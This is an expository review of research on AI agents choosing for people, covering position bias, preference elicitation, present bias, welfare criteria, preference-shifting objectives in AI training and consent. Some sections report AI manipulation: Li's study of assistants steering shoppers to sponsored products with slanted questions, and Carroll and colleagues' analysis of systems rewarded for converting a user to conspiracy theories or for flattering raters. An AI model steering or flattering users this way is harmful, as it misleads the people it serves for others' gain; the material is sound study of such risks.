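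Position doesn't always matter this much. Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that agents search more extensively than people and are less likely to skip a listing because it ranks low. The agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, but greater reasoning effort reduced that tendency. A low rank is probably a smaller handicap when the agent reads most of the list than when the best product is dozens of pages away.

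### Tastes that the instruction leaves out

Most requests don't have one right answer. An agent asked for a film or a book has to guess the person's taste, and it may fall back on what most people like. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that shopping agents concentrate their purchases on a few products and their choices change when developers update the underlying model.

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, compared agents' choices with those of the people they were choosing for. In the first of two studies, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two Facebook pages that a user already followed. It chose the more popular page slightly more often than chance, and giving it a description of the user reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it.

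In the second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from lists of 150, and agents then chose the same number for them. An agent that knew nothing about the person picked far more popular titles than the person did. But an agent with a summary of the person's past ChatGPT conversations picked less popular titles than the person did, and a narrower range of them by one of two measures. Agents therefore don't always make people's choices more ordinary. One weakness of the agents that relied on the summary was that their picks were hardly any more adventurous for people with unusual tastes than for everyone else.

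Information about the user can also mislead an agent. Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, asked models for recommendations based on someone's history of films or music, then added one true sentence about the person's gender or age. The recommendations moved towards what was popular in that group, even though the history hadn't changed. As a retest control, they reworded the request without adding the sentence. This also changed the lists, but by less on average.

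### Questions that shape the instruction

An agent can reduce guesswork by asking the user what she wants, but its choice of question affects which preferences she can state. Li (2026) tested this in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* with simulated shoppers. Each shopper had fixed weights on three product features and answered one question truthfully. A separate program then recommended one of two products, with no information about which was sponsored.

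In one example, the sponsored headphones score 10 for comfort and their rival scores 4. The two score the same on battery life, and on a third feature the rival scores 9 and the sponsored pair 4. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who gives comfort a weight of 0.22 and battery life 0.10 truthfully answers "comfort", and the assistant recommends the sponsored pair. But she gives the third feature a weight of 0.68. By the study's measure, the rival is worth 0.760 to her and the sponsored pair 0.525.

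Across 40 cases, the program recommended the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% of the time after questions designed to hide the competing product's main advantage. The slanted questions left 12 shoppers worse off and none better off. When Li only told the question-writing model that the platform would profit from a sale and asked it to stay helpful, the recommendations didn't change. The experiment therefore shows that a company could deliberately steer recommendations with slanted questions, but it gives no evidence that assistants do this unprompted.

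Real shoppers might also resist slanted questions better than simulated ones, who couldn't volunteer anything. A traveller whose assistant asks whether she would rather have a view or a good breakfast can reply that she mostly wants to sleep. If she only answers the question, her recorded preference will be true and the booking will match it, but the record will leave out her wish to sleep. A language model that checked 20 of the slanted conversations rated every recommendation as consistent with what the shopper had said, including five that served the shopper clearly worse than the alternative. It identified that the questions had left out an important trade-off only because Li had asked it to check for that separately.

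## Whether earlier statements or later choices better predict satisfaction

An agent that books what a traveller first asked for may give her a place she no longer wants, but following her latest clicks may lead to a stay she regrets. A full test of which better predicts her satisfaction would record what she said beforehand, what she chose in the moment and how she felt about the stay afterwards. Most of the relevant studies record only two of these.

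### What people would ideally like to read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing this question in an experiment with news articles, reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They distinguished how much someone actually wants to read an article from how much she would ideally want to. For example, she might be drawn to a celebrity paternity scandal but wish she were drawn to personal finance tips.

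First, 898 people rated 52 articles on both scales, and the researchers used the ratings to train software that predicts each preference. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants said how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now or save it for later. The software then recommended one of ten other articles. Some people got the article it predicted they would actually most want to read, others got the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, and the rest got a random one. Participants could accept the recommendation or choose to get a random article from the ten. Whatever they chose, everyone read the recommended article, so the later ratings don't come only from people who were keen on it.

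Both kinds of personal recommendation beat random ones on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two methods picked different articles. Apart from the first and last rows, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
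| Expected it to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Which preference better predicts satisfaction depends on what satisfaction means. People enjoyed the articles they actually wanted more, but felt better off after the ones they ideally wanted. They also placed slightly more value on the service that recommended the articles they ideally wanted.

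The comparison somewhat favored the "ideal" recommendation. Among about 450 people in the first group whose two recommendations would have differed, the "ideal" article scored 15 points higher out of 100 than the other on how much they ideally wanted to read it, and only 4 points lower on how much they actually wanted to. People might resent the "ideal" recommendation more when the alternative is more tempting.

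Reading the articles also hardly changed the gap between the groups in how much better off people felt, which was 0.69 points before reading and 0.71 afterwards. People may have predicted their reactions well, or they may have repeated an opinion formed from the headline, since finance tips sound as if they should help. Asking a month later whether anyone had saved money would have been more informative.

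### Posts that people react to

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking software would have shown the person, which it selected by predicting reactions such as replying or lingering. The other was the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants read the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar posts.

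Overall, users rated the software's selection 0.06 standard deviations higher than the other set, a tiny difference. But they rated the software's political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political posts in the other set. The software's political posts also expressed much more anger and left readers angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer, so the preference for it was clearer in users' behaviour than in their ratings.

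These opinions came after reading, so they are closer to reports of satisfaction than to preferences stated in advance. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and more happiness, but this doesn't show that people would be more satisfied with it, because the researchers used the ratings to build it. The feed was also less hostile, mainly because it left out posts from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

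In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter. They compared each person's ranking of 19 values, such as tradition and caring, with the values expressed in posts. People's stated values correlated moderately with the values in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with the values that the ranking software promoted (−0.15). This mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

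The posts people liked or reposted fitted their stated values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to hardly did. People often reply in order to argue, and X's software may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence on replies is thin, because they made up only 6.8% of reactions and the researchers had just 961 reactions from 149 people to analyse. Still, a user's decision about whom to follow seems a better guide to her stated values than her replies are. Epstein and colleagues didn't measure whether people were more satisfied with posts that matched their values.

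### Choosing ahead of time

People choosing ahead of time follow their idea of what they want, but on the spot they react to the options in front of them. This difference alone can make the two choices disagree, even if people learn nothing in between. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) offered people lowbrow films, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and highbrow ones, such as *Schindler's List*. When picking a film for that night, 66% chose a lowbrow one. The share fell to 37% for the next Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that.

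The usual explanation is present bias, which means that people give extra weight to whatever they will get immediately. In a simple version:

value = immediate benefit + β × later benefits

Here β is a number below 1. Suppose a comedy gives a viewer 6 points of pleasure while she watches it, and a serious film gives her 3 points while she watches and 5 afterwards. If β is 0.5, she prefers the comedy tonight, by 6 to 5.5. When she chooses for next week, all the benefits lie in the future, so she halves them all and prefers the serious film, by 4 to 3. Her tastes and information are the same both times. Any β below 0.6 would produce the switch.

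Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, found some evidence of this in four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-mail service. Customers on its most popular plan kept a ranked list of films to rent, held three discs at a time and paid no late fees. The list showed what they chose in advance, and the order in which they returned the discs suggested which they watched first. Volunteers rated 500 of the films on how much each was a film people "should" watch and how much it was one they "want" to watch, and the researchers used these ratings to estimate scores for the rest.

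The data covered 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers, who kept highbrow films longer. The researchers estimated that the same customer would keep a 1942 war documentary about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. In 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other, customers returned the second film first 13.3% of the time when the first was more highbrow, and 11.3% of the time when it was less highbrow. The 11.3% is a rough baseline, since people reorder films for many reasons. Present bias therefore explains only a small part of the reversals, although this estimate is probably too low because some customers must have finished the first film before the second arrived.

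The extra delay in watching highbrow films shrank as the same customers gained experience. Milkman and colleagues take this as a sign that customers had been procrastinating and learned to do it less, even though waiting for the right mood to watch a documentary could be sensible. Customers didn't respond by renting fewer highbrow films, so they seem to have favored their earlier choices. The records don't show whether they enjoyed the films more as a result.

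In a separate survey of 121 people who had watched films out of order in this way, 64.5% said the other film was more appealing at the time, and 31.4% said they were saving the highbrow one for the right mood. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that people often know which option they prefer without knowing how they decided, so these answers may be unreliable.

Choices made ahead of time can also predict satisfaction poorly. In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) found that people who choose several things at once for later pick more variety than people who choose each one just before consuming it. A shopper who orders three flavours of yoghurt for the week may find by Thursday that she only wanted strawberry. Some of the people who picked a serious film for next Wednesday may also have wanted a change from tonight's comedy.

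The earlier choice is sometimes the more indulgent one. In *Self-Control for the Righteous*, Kivetz and Simonson (2002) describe consumers who struggle to choose a luxury, such as a cruise, over saving, and who may commit to the luxury in advance.

### Timing in the other studies

A retest control can account for present bias only if its members face the same delay and the same immediate reward as everyone else. Suppose one group reads reviews and books a room for tonight, while the control group only restates which guesthouse it prefers. The difference between the groups will include the effect of present bias as well as the effect of the reviews.

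In the simple model of present bias, preferences switch only if one of the two choices takes effect immediately. Applicants to German universities made both their July and August rankings before their courses began, and New York families made both lists of schools before the school year started, so present bias should have had little effect on either group. It is more likely to have affected the MIT students, because a wallet with a convenient phone app was useful immediately, while any harm from losing privacy would come later. Some of the gap between what they said about privacy and what they chose might therefore have appeared even if the wallets had been in a different order and they had seen no comparison table.

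### Problems with asking afterwards

The information that changed someone's choice can also change how satisfied she says she is, as predicted ratings did for television programmes. A traveller who has read four paragraphs about the sunrise may rate the harbour a point higher for its view, and a researcher could mistake that extra point for evidence that she was right to switch.

Choosing between closely matched things also tends to raise people's opinion of the one they take. Both effects favour the later choice, because the reviews promoted it and she acted on it. They matter less in the experiment with news articles, where both groups received a recommendation and the researchers randomly assigned which kind each person got.

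Satisfaction judged from memory may also fail to reflect how long an experience lasted. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, had 32 people rate their feelings during pleasant and unpleasant film clips and then judge each clip as a whole. The length of the clips had little effect on the overall judgements. If holidays work the same way, a traveller who slept badly for a week may complain little more than one who slept badly for a night.

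She also can't report how much she would have enjoyed the farm. To find out, researchers could record guests' first rankings, show them reviews, and let them choose again. Of the guests who switched, they could send a random half to their original choice and the rest to their new one, then ask everyone about their stay some weeks later. This would still slightly favour the later choice, because people tend to be happier when they get what they last asked for. The experiment with celebrity quizzes avoids some of these problems by measuring earnings. A glowing review can change how much someone says she enjoyed a quiz, but not how much she earned from it.

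### When each is the better guide

Earlier statements probably predict satisfaction better when the later option is immediately tempting and its drawbacks come afterwards, especially if the person has faced the same choice many times. News articles and social media feeds fit this description. Even there, the earlier statement predicts whether people feel better off, while their inclination in the moment predicts whether they enjoy themselves. *Human bias in algorithm design* proposes adding stated preferences to behavioural data instead of replacing one with the other, which fits these results.

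When only a sales pitch or an invented number came between an earlier statement and a choice, the statement should also predict satisfaction better, because the person has learned nothing about how much she will like the result. This is an inference, since the experiments with sales pitches didn't measure lasting satisfaction. For example, readers who kept a promoted ebook after learning about the sponsorship had not yet read it.

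Later choices predict satisfaction better when people have learned something relevant since their earlier statements. In the quiz market, ratings raised earnings where tastes agreed, but not where they differed. People also had better grounds for choosing their next conversation partner after talking to a stranger for five minutes than after only imagining the conversation. Someone choosing yoghurt on Thursday probably knows what she wants that day better than she did on Monday.

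The traveller who said she wanted quiet should therefore book the place on the harbour if a review told her that the noisy bar had closed. But if she is booking for the same night, tired from driving and drawn by a photograph of the sunrise, her earlier remark probably better predicts how she will feel in the morning.

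## Which preference should count in judging welfare

Even after asking the traveller how she slept, someone has to decide which of her answers to count when judging whether she booked well. In the experiment with news articles, people enjoyed one kind of article more but felt better off after reading the other. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing between a person's conflicting preferences, but none works in every case.

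### Four candidates for one booking

Suppose the traveller starts with her original weights, 0.8 on quiet and 0.2 on view, and so ranks the farm above the harbour. An assistant then truthfully tells her that the harbour has new double glazing, which raises its quiet score from 6 to 7. It also describes the sunrise at length, and her weight on quiet falls to 0.75. She books the harbour, and later learns that the harbour pays the assistant a commission.

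| What has changed | Farm | Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Only the double glazing | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Only her weights | 7.25 | 6.75 |
| Both | 7.25 | 7.5 |

Neither the fact nor the sales talk would have changed her booking alone, but together they did.

If her earlier statement counts, she should have booked the farm. The main reason to count it is that nobody with a commission influenced it. But she made it without knowing about the double glazing. If the glazing had made the harbour much quieter, holding her to that statement would have given her the worse place by her own standards.

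If we judge her welfare by the choice she made, the harbour was best. This rule takes account of everything she has learned, and nobody has to second-guess her. It also implies that persuasion can never lead her to the wrong place, because whatever she books is right by definition. By this rule, the best book for many readers in the ebook experiment was whichever one the researchers happened to promote.

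Another candidate is what the economist John Harsanyi called in 1977 a person's true preferences, those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in a suitable state of mind for choosing. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed a variation, in which what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of herself would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk is hard to digest, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. Railton's variation matters because knowledge can change a person's needs. Someone who knew everything about a town would have no use for a guided tour, but she might still want her uninformed self to take one.

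Full information works well as a standard for Lonnie, who wants to feel better and is wrong about how. It works less well for the traveller. Once she knows about the glazing, she prefers the farm if her weight on quiet is 0.8 and the harbour if it is 0.75, and no further fact about either place determines which weight is right. Harsanyi might reply that she should picture both the sunrise and a bad night's sleep clearly before deciding. But the assistant's paragraphs also helped her picture something clearly, and it is hard to say how much of that help is too much. Nobody can observe the informed choice, so whoever estimates it may rely on their own tastes.

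Her judgement after disclosure is easier to observe. Someone tells her about the commission and lets her choose again, much as Salvi and colleagues did with ebooks. If she then discounts the sunrise and returns to her original weights, she will pick the farm by 0.2 points. But she may stop believing in the double glazing, which is real. Or she may keep picturing the sunrise, because learning why someone described it doesn't make her forget the description. Disclosure would be a better test if someone else confirmed the facts and she chose again a few days later.

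### Ranking options only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid having to name one of her choices as the true one. Under their criterion, an option x is better for her than y only if she never chooses y when x is available:

x P* y if, in every relevant situation (X, d) where X contains both x and y, she does not choose y

Here X is the set of options and d is an "ancillary condition", such as a frame, that may affect a person's choice but that an outsider should ignore in judging the result. To separate ancillary conditions from features of the options, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else chooses for her. A red car is still red if a friend picks it, so colour is a feature of the car. The time at which she would have picked it doesn't carry over to the friend's decision, so it is an ancillary condition.

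The criterion never ranks options in a circle, however erratic the traveller's choices are. Under it, an outsider also can't call another option better than one she chose in a relevant situation. But it leaves many pairs of options unranked. Suppose she picks the farm after reading a plain description of both places, including the double glazing, and picks the harbour when four paragraphs on the sunrise follow the same facts. Then neither place is better for her by this criterion, and an adviser using it has no reason to send her to one over the other. Learning how she chooses in more situations can't restore the ranking, because one contrary choice removes it.

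Asking a person which of her two conflicting choices she trusts doesn't help much, because her answer is another choice made under particular conditions. If she would choose the farm a week ahead but the harbour on the day, she will probably favour the farm when asked a week ahead which choice should stand. Anyone who doubts that answer can only ask her another question, which raises the same problem.

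To recover a ranking, researchers have to exclude one of the situations, and Bernheim and Rangel want them to have a reason other than disliking the result. The main reason they accept is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look left for traffic that comes from the right, and nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. A simple test of what a person knew, or her admission that she had misread something, might also be enough. Bernheim and Rangel are more doubtful about excluding a choice because it is rare, since someone who usually hears muddled explanations may choose best on the one occasion when she gets a clear one.

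These reasons apply more clearly to deception than to persuasion. If the assistant had falsely said that every room at the harbour faced the sea, researchers could exclude the booking and conclude that the farm was better. They would have no grounds to exclude it if the traveller understood both places and came to care more about the view. Similarly, in the ebook experiment, they could exclude the choices of readers who believed the assistant's unsupported claims about critics, but not those of readers who were swayed only by its enthusiasm.

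### What the wallet choices reveal

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion requires knowing what the same person would choose in several frames, but most data include only one choice per person. Each MIT student, for example, saw the digital wallets in a single random order. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to learn about a group's preferences from such data.

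The wallet results illustrate the method if we group the four wallets into two options, bank-like or not. When a bank-like wallet was listed first, 78% of students chose one, compared with 65% otherwise. The 65% chose a bank-like wallet even though another kind was listed first, so they would presumably have chosen one in either order. Likewise, the 22% who didn't choose a bank-like wallet when one was listed first would presumably not have chosen one in the other order either.

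| Type of student | Bank-like wallet first | Another wallet first | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses bank-like | Bank-like | Bank-like | 65% |
| Never chooses bank-like | Other | Other | 22% |
| Follows the order | Bank-like | Other | 13% |

The first two rows contain the consistent choosers, who make up 87% of students. Of these, 75% (65 of every 87) prefer a bank-like wallet. Calculating this share does not require identifying the individual students.

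The calculation rests on four assumptions. List order must not change which wallet a student would be better off with. The order must be unrelated to the students' tastes, which random assignment ensures. Students who would choose the same way in both orders must really prefer what they choose. And no student may choose a bank-like wallet only when it is not at the top.

If a few students are contrary, the method counts them as consistent. If 10% were contrary, only 55% of students would always choose a bank-like wallet and 12% would never choose one, so the true share among consistent choosers would be 55 out of 67, or 82%. Contrary students therefore make the calculated share too close to an even split, so 75% is a minimum.

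The third assumption is more worrying. If present bias led students in both orders to overvalue a convenient phone app, many would consistently choose a bank-like wallet and still be mistaken. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method can't detect an error that doesn't vary with the frame.

The choices of students who follow the order don't show what they prefer. Depending on how many of them prefer bank-like wallets, the share of all students who do is between 65% and 78%. Allowing for students who choose against the order widens that range to between 43% and 100%. So although most students chose a bank-like wallet under either order, most might have been better off with something else.

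People whose choices follow the order of the options may have different tastes from everyone else, because people who care more about a decision may be less likely to go along with the order. In company pension records, Goldin and Reck found that employees' preferences about joining were strongly related to how much the default affected them. One remedy is to compare people whose choices change with the order or default to people whose choices don't, matching them on other traits such as age and income.

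Another approach is to find something that changes how susceptible people are to the frame without changing what they want, such as having to memorise a ten-digit number while choosing. The table comparing the wallets doesn't clearly qualify, because it also gave students new information that may have changed their preferences.

In the ebook experiment, the consistent choosers were a misleading guide to what all readers preferred. Assuming the sales pitch put nobody off, about 20% of readers would have taken the sponsored book with or without the pitch and 39% would have refused it either way, so about a third of the consistent choosers preferred it. But each reader's sponsored book was picked at random from five, so only about a fifth of all readers should have liked theirs best. The share was higher among consistent choosers because the pitch had persuaded many readers who preferred another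 book to take the sponsored one, which excluded them from the group.

### Whether there is a settled preference to find

Goldin and Reck's method recovers a preference that the order of a list may have hidden. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, doubts that such a preference need exist. He argues that many behavioural economists picture a rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, and assume that a person without lapses of attention, knowledge and self-control would have consistent preferences. He says they haven't explained what mental process would produce those preferences. Sugden suggests that people's thoughts about what matters in life may depend on context as much as their choices do.

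If he is right, the 13% of students who followed the list may have had no preference between the wallets, and there may be no correct weight for the traveller to give to quiet. Goldin and Reck allow for this. Someone who thinks that inconsistent choosers lack a preference worth counting can use the 75% figure without going further.

Sugden doesn't object to every correction. In an example of Bernheim's, Norma picks a yellow box because she wrongly remembers it as containing bananas. It contains pears, and if she had looked, she would have picked the red box, which contains apples. Sugden accepts that it may be unobjectionable to conclude that the red box is better for her.

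Sugden disagrees with Bernheim about a harder case, in which people value the same investment differently depending on how it is described. For example, £100 growing at 7% a year for ten years is the same investment as £100 that becomes £197 after ten years. If a person misunderstands compound interest, Bernheim and his co-workers treat her valuation based on the final sum as the correct one. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, and neither is more correct. A person untrained in finance probably doesn't work out the payments and then apply a fixed attitude to waiting, so there may be no correct valuation to compare hers with.

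Bernheim replies that he corrects only errors of fact or logic and leaves people's direct judgements alone, though he writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that he no longer agrees with all his earlier positions. His reply seems fair when someone would have rejected an investment had she known the final sum. But it doesn't show that framing has no effect on how she values that sum.

Sugden reports a different defence from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who argues that an informed preference could be one the person would reach by reasoning well from her current interests, even if it isn't already hidden in her mind. Sugden replies that those interests may be no more stable than her choices. Sunrises, for example, seem important to the traveller while she is reading about one. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has defended many policies to correct people's errors, argues more practically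 that some mistakes are so obvious and harmful that policymakers needn't wait for a theory of them. This is persuasive for pedestrians who look the wrong way, but less so for someone choosing between quiet and a view.

### Judging by opportunities

Sugden proposes judging an economic arrangement by the opportunities it gives people, whether or not their preferences are consistent. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. A larger pension is better than a smaller one, even though the buyer does not know whether she will want to spend it at 70 on a cruise, care or charity. A financial adviser can recommend the larger one without deciding what ought to matter in her life.

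By this standard, the traveller loses nothing when the assistant talks her into booking the harbour, provided she could still have booked the farm on the same terms. She would lose something if the assistant refused to book the farm or if the farm cost more through the assistant. Sugden also accepts rules that correct people's errors when those people agree that they are errors. Most people would admit that they don't read the small print when renewing insurance, so they might welcome a regulator who makes the important clauses prominent. A traveller who admits that she can't spot a hidden commission could want a disclosure rule for the same reason. Sunstein supports fuel-efficiency rules for cars because he thinks buyers neglect running costs, but Sugden would first ask whether the buyers agree that they do.

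One objection is that people don't always want more options. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) argues that Sugden's standard assumes people unsure of their future preferences will reject any restriction on themselves. But someone who expects to be tempted may want fewer options and so prefer a booking she can't change. Sugden concedes that he said relatively little about people who recognise their own self-control problems, and may have been too casual in doubting that there are many. Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025), in *Taking psychology seriously*, call his standard a step in the right direction but insufficient. They assess it using self-determination theory, which concerns people's psychological needs, such as autonomy and competence.

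Sugden also discusses the residents of a small town where a hypermarket opens. They may wish they could stay away, because they fear how it will change their preferences, but find its range and prices too tempting. They therefore have a reason to object to the hypermarket even though it gives them more options. Sugden's standard does little to address this objection, because it measures what people can choose, not how their wants change.

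### A system that changes the preferences it serves

An AI system that learns from its users can also change what they want, and its training may reward it for doing so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this mathematically. In standard models of AI training, a fixed reward function scores each action, and the system learns to get the highest total. Carroll and colleagues let the function change:

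total = Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed over each step t

Here s_t is the situation, a_t is the system's action, s_{t+1} is the situation that follows, and θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Because the system's actions can change θ, a designer has to decide whether to judge each step by the person's evaluation before the change, her evaluation after it, or some combination of the two.

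In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them is ahead after three exposures, so over any period at least that long it does best by converting him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

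| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can favour making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make her miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have held at each moment without the system | Rules out improving on that path, and can still favour harmful influence |
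| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if her preferences develop as they would have without the system | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Misses delayed costs and doesn't prevent all influence |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen version of her | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | All the versions of her that could arise | May permit only doing nothing |

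Several of these correspond to ways of judging the traveller's booking. Initial reward is based on what she said earlier, real-time reward is based on her choices as she makes them, and privileged reward could be based on what she would prefer if she were fully informed.

Optimising for later preferences gives a system the most freedom to manipulate. With final reward, a single exposure is enough to make converting Bob the best action, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts. Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Raters judge each answer after reading it, so training can favour answers that win them over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

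Optimising for a person's earlier preferences seems safer, because changing what the person wants later won't improve the system's score, but it can also fail. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him, and if he later stops believing them, it will convince him again. Updating the system regularly may not help, because it will have kept Bob believing conspiracy theories, so he will ask for more of them.

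A system that follows someone's earlier preferences can even lead that person to abandon them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, however unhappy he is. The assistant has no incentive to change his preference, but following that preference leads him into a life that changes it.

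Looking further ahead isn't a general solution, because it gives a system time to benefit from converting Bob. But a system that looks only one step ahead misses some later harms. For example, it will keep showing clickbait, which gets a reader's attention today but lowers her trust in later recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, lets a system act only if every version of the person that could arise would consider the result at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no other policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. A tutor whose pupils would be glad of the lessons both before and after could pass this test. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone passes. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion has much the same weakness, because it too ranks options only when conflicting points of view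 agree. An economist can leave two guesthouses unranked, but an assistant asked to book one has to choose, and the traveller may lose the room if it does nothing.

These deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows how the person's preferences will change, which makes the problem easier than it is. Even with that assumption, the mathematics doesn't determine which objective is right. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that a child resists and later loves, the numbers would be the same, but many parents would approve. Someone has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable to tell the two cases apart.

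### Standards for the adviser

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant because they change and depend on context. It proposes that AI systems follow standards appropriate to their social roles, which for a general-purpose assistant means acting as a good assistant would. It also proposes that everyone with a stake in a system help negotiate its standards.

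In the traveller's case, a good assistant would presumably mention the double glazing, disclose the commission and remind her that she had asked for quiet. If she still wanted the harbour, the assistant would book it. Nobody would need to calculate how much she truly values quiet, and outsiders could check whether the assistant had followed the standard. The standard doesn't resolve every conflict between early and late preferences, though. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. People who agree that it should be a good assistant could still disagree about whether it should place the order. Hotels and booking sites also have a stake in the standards for travel assistants, and may want weaker rules on commissions than travellers do.

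Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on how a system may shape people's preferences, since it can't avoid shaping them at all. They criticise ParetoUD for probably recommending inaction in most real situations. Their own proposal lets a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints:

- It should not create lasting conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
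- She should still endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- It should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her future options open.

To apply the third constraint, Kanwal and Tran compare the traveller's expected preferences at each step with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. They limit both the gap at any one step and the sum of the gaps over time. If an assistant lowers her weight on quiet by 0.05 for ten trips, the gaps add up to 0.5, the same as for a change of 0.25 that lasts two trips. A small but lasting influence can therefore count as much toward the limit on the sum as a large one that soon wears off.

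The constraints have to be used together. The converted Bob would happily endorse his conversion, so his later approval offers no protection against successful manipulation. The limits on false beliefs and on rapid change would have to prevent it. But a limit on change could also block something worthwhile, such as a first stay by the sea that teaches the traveller how much she loves a view.

Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the limits and the choice of baseline. They note that minimal intervention is a poor baseline when existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, and suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. A travel assistant could be compared with a plain list of guesthouses, a page of reviews or a good human travel agent. An agent who knew the coast might also have talked her into the harbour, in which case the assistant's influence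 would hardly count against its limit.

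## When consent given in advance still holds

Even if everyone agreed that the harbour was better for the traveller, the assistant would still need her permission to charge her card. A preference is a state of mind, while consent is an act that gives others a right they would not otherwise have. A person can want a room without agreeing to pay for it, or agree to an operation she dreads.

Consent changes what other people are allowed to do, so it has to meet conditions that preferences don't. In medicine, the doctor must disclose the relevant facts, and the patient must understand them, agree voluntarily and have capacity, the mental ability to make the decision. A patient can prefer a treatment without knowing the relevant facts, but if she signs a consent form without knowing them, her signature may not give the doctor permission to treat her.

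When someone's earlier and later wishes conflict, it helps to ask three separate questions. Does her earlier consent still hold given what she has learned since? Was it valid if somebody steered her towards it? If she once refused something and now seems to accept it, which answer should count?

### When new facts arrive

Suppose a patient agrees on Monday to an operation on Friday. If she changes her mind on Thursday, she can withdraw. The case is harder if she hasn't withdrawn because nobody has told her that the surgeon now expects a higher risk of nerve damage.

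Doctors can't ask for consent again after every new fact. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. The court was deciding what doctors must disclose before treatment, but its test also works for deciding whether earlier consent still holds. Doctors have reason to ask again if the risk of nerve damage has doubled, but usually not if only the order of the day's operations has changed.

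A fact can be material without changing the decision. The harbour's new double glazing, for example, would not have changed the traveller's booking by itself, but she would probably still want to know about it. If the assistant tells her only when its own calculations favour a different option, it is making the decision that her consent was supposed to leave to her.

### An earlier refusal and a later yes

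A patient with capacity can withdraw a refusal as easily as a consent, so the two conflict seriously only after she loses capacity. Some people prepare for this by writing an advance directive, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes as instructions for future medical decisions.

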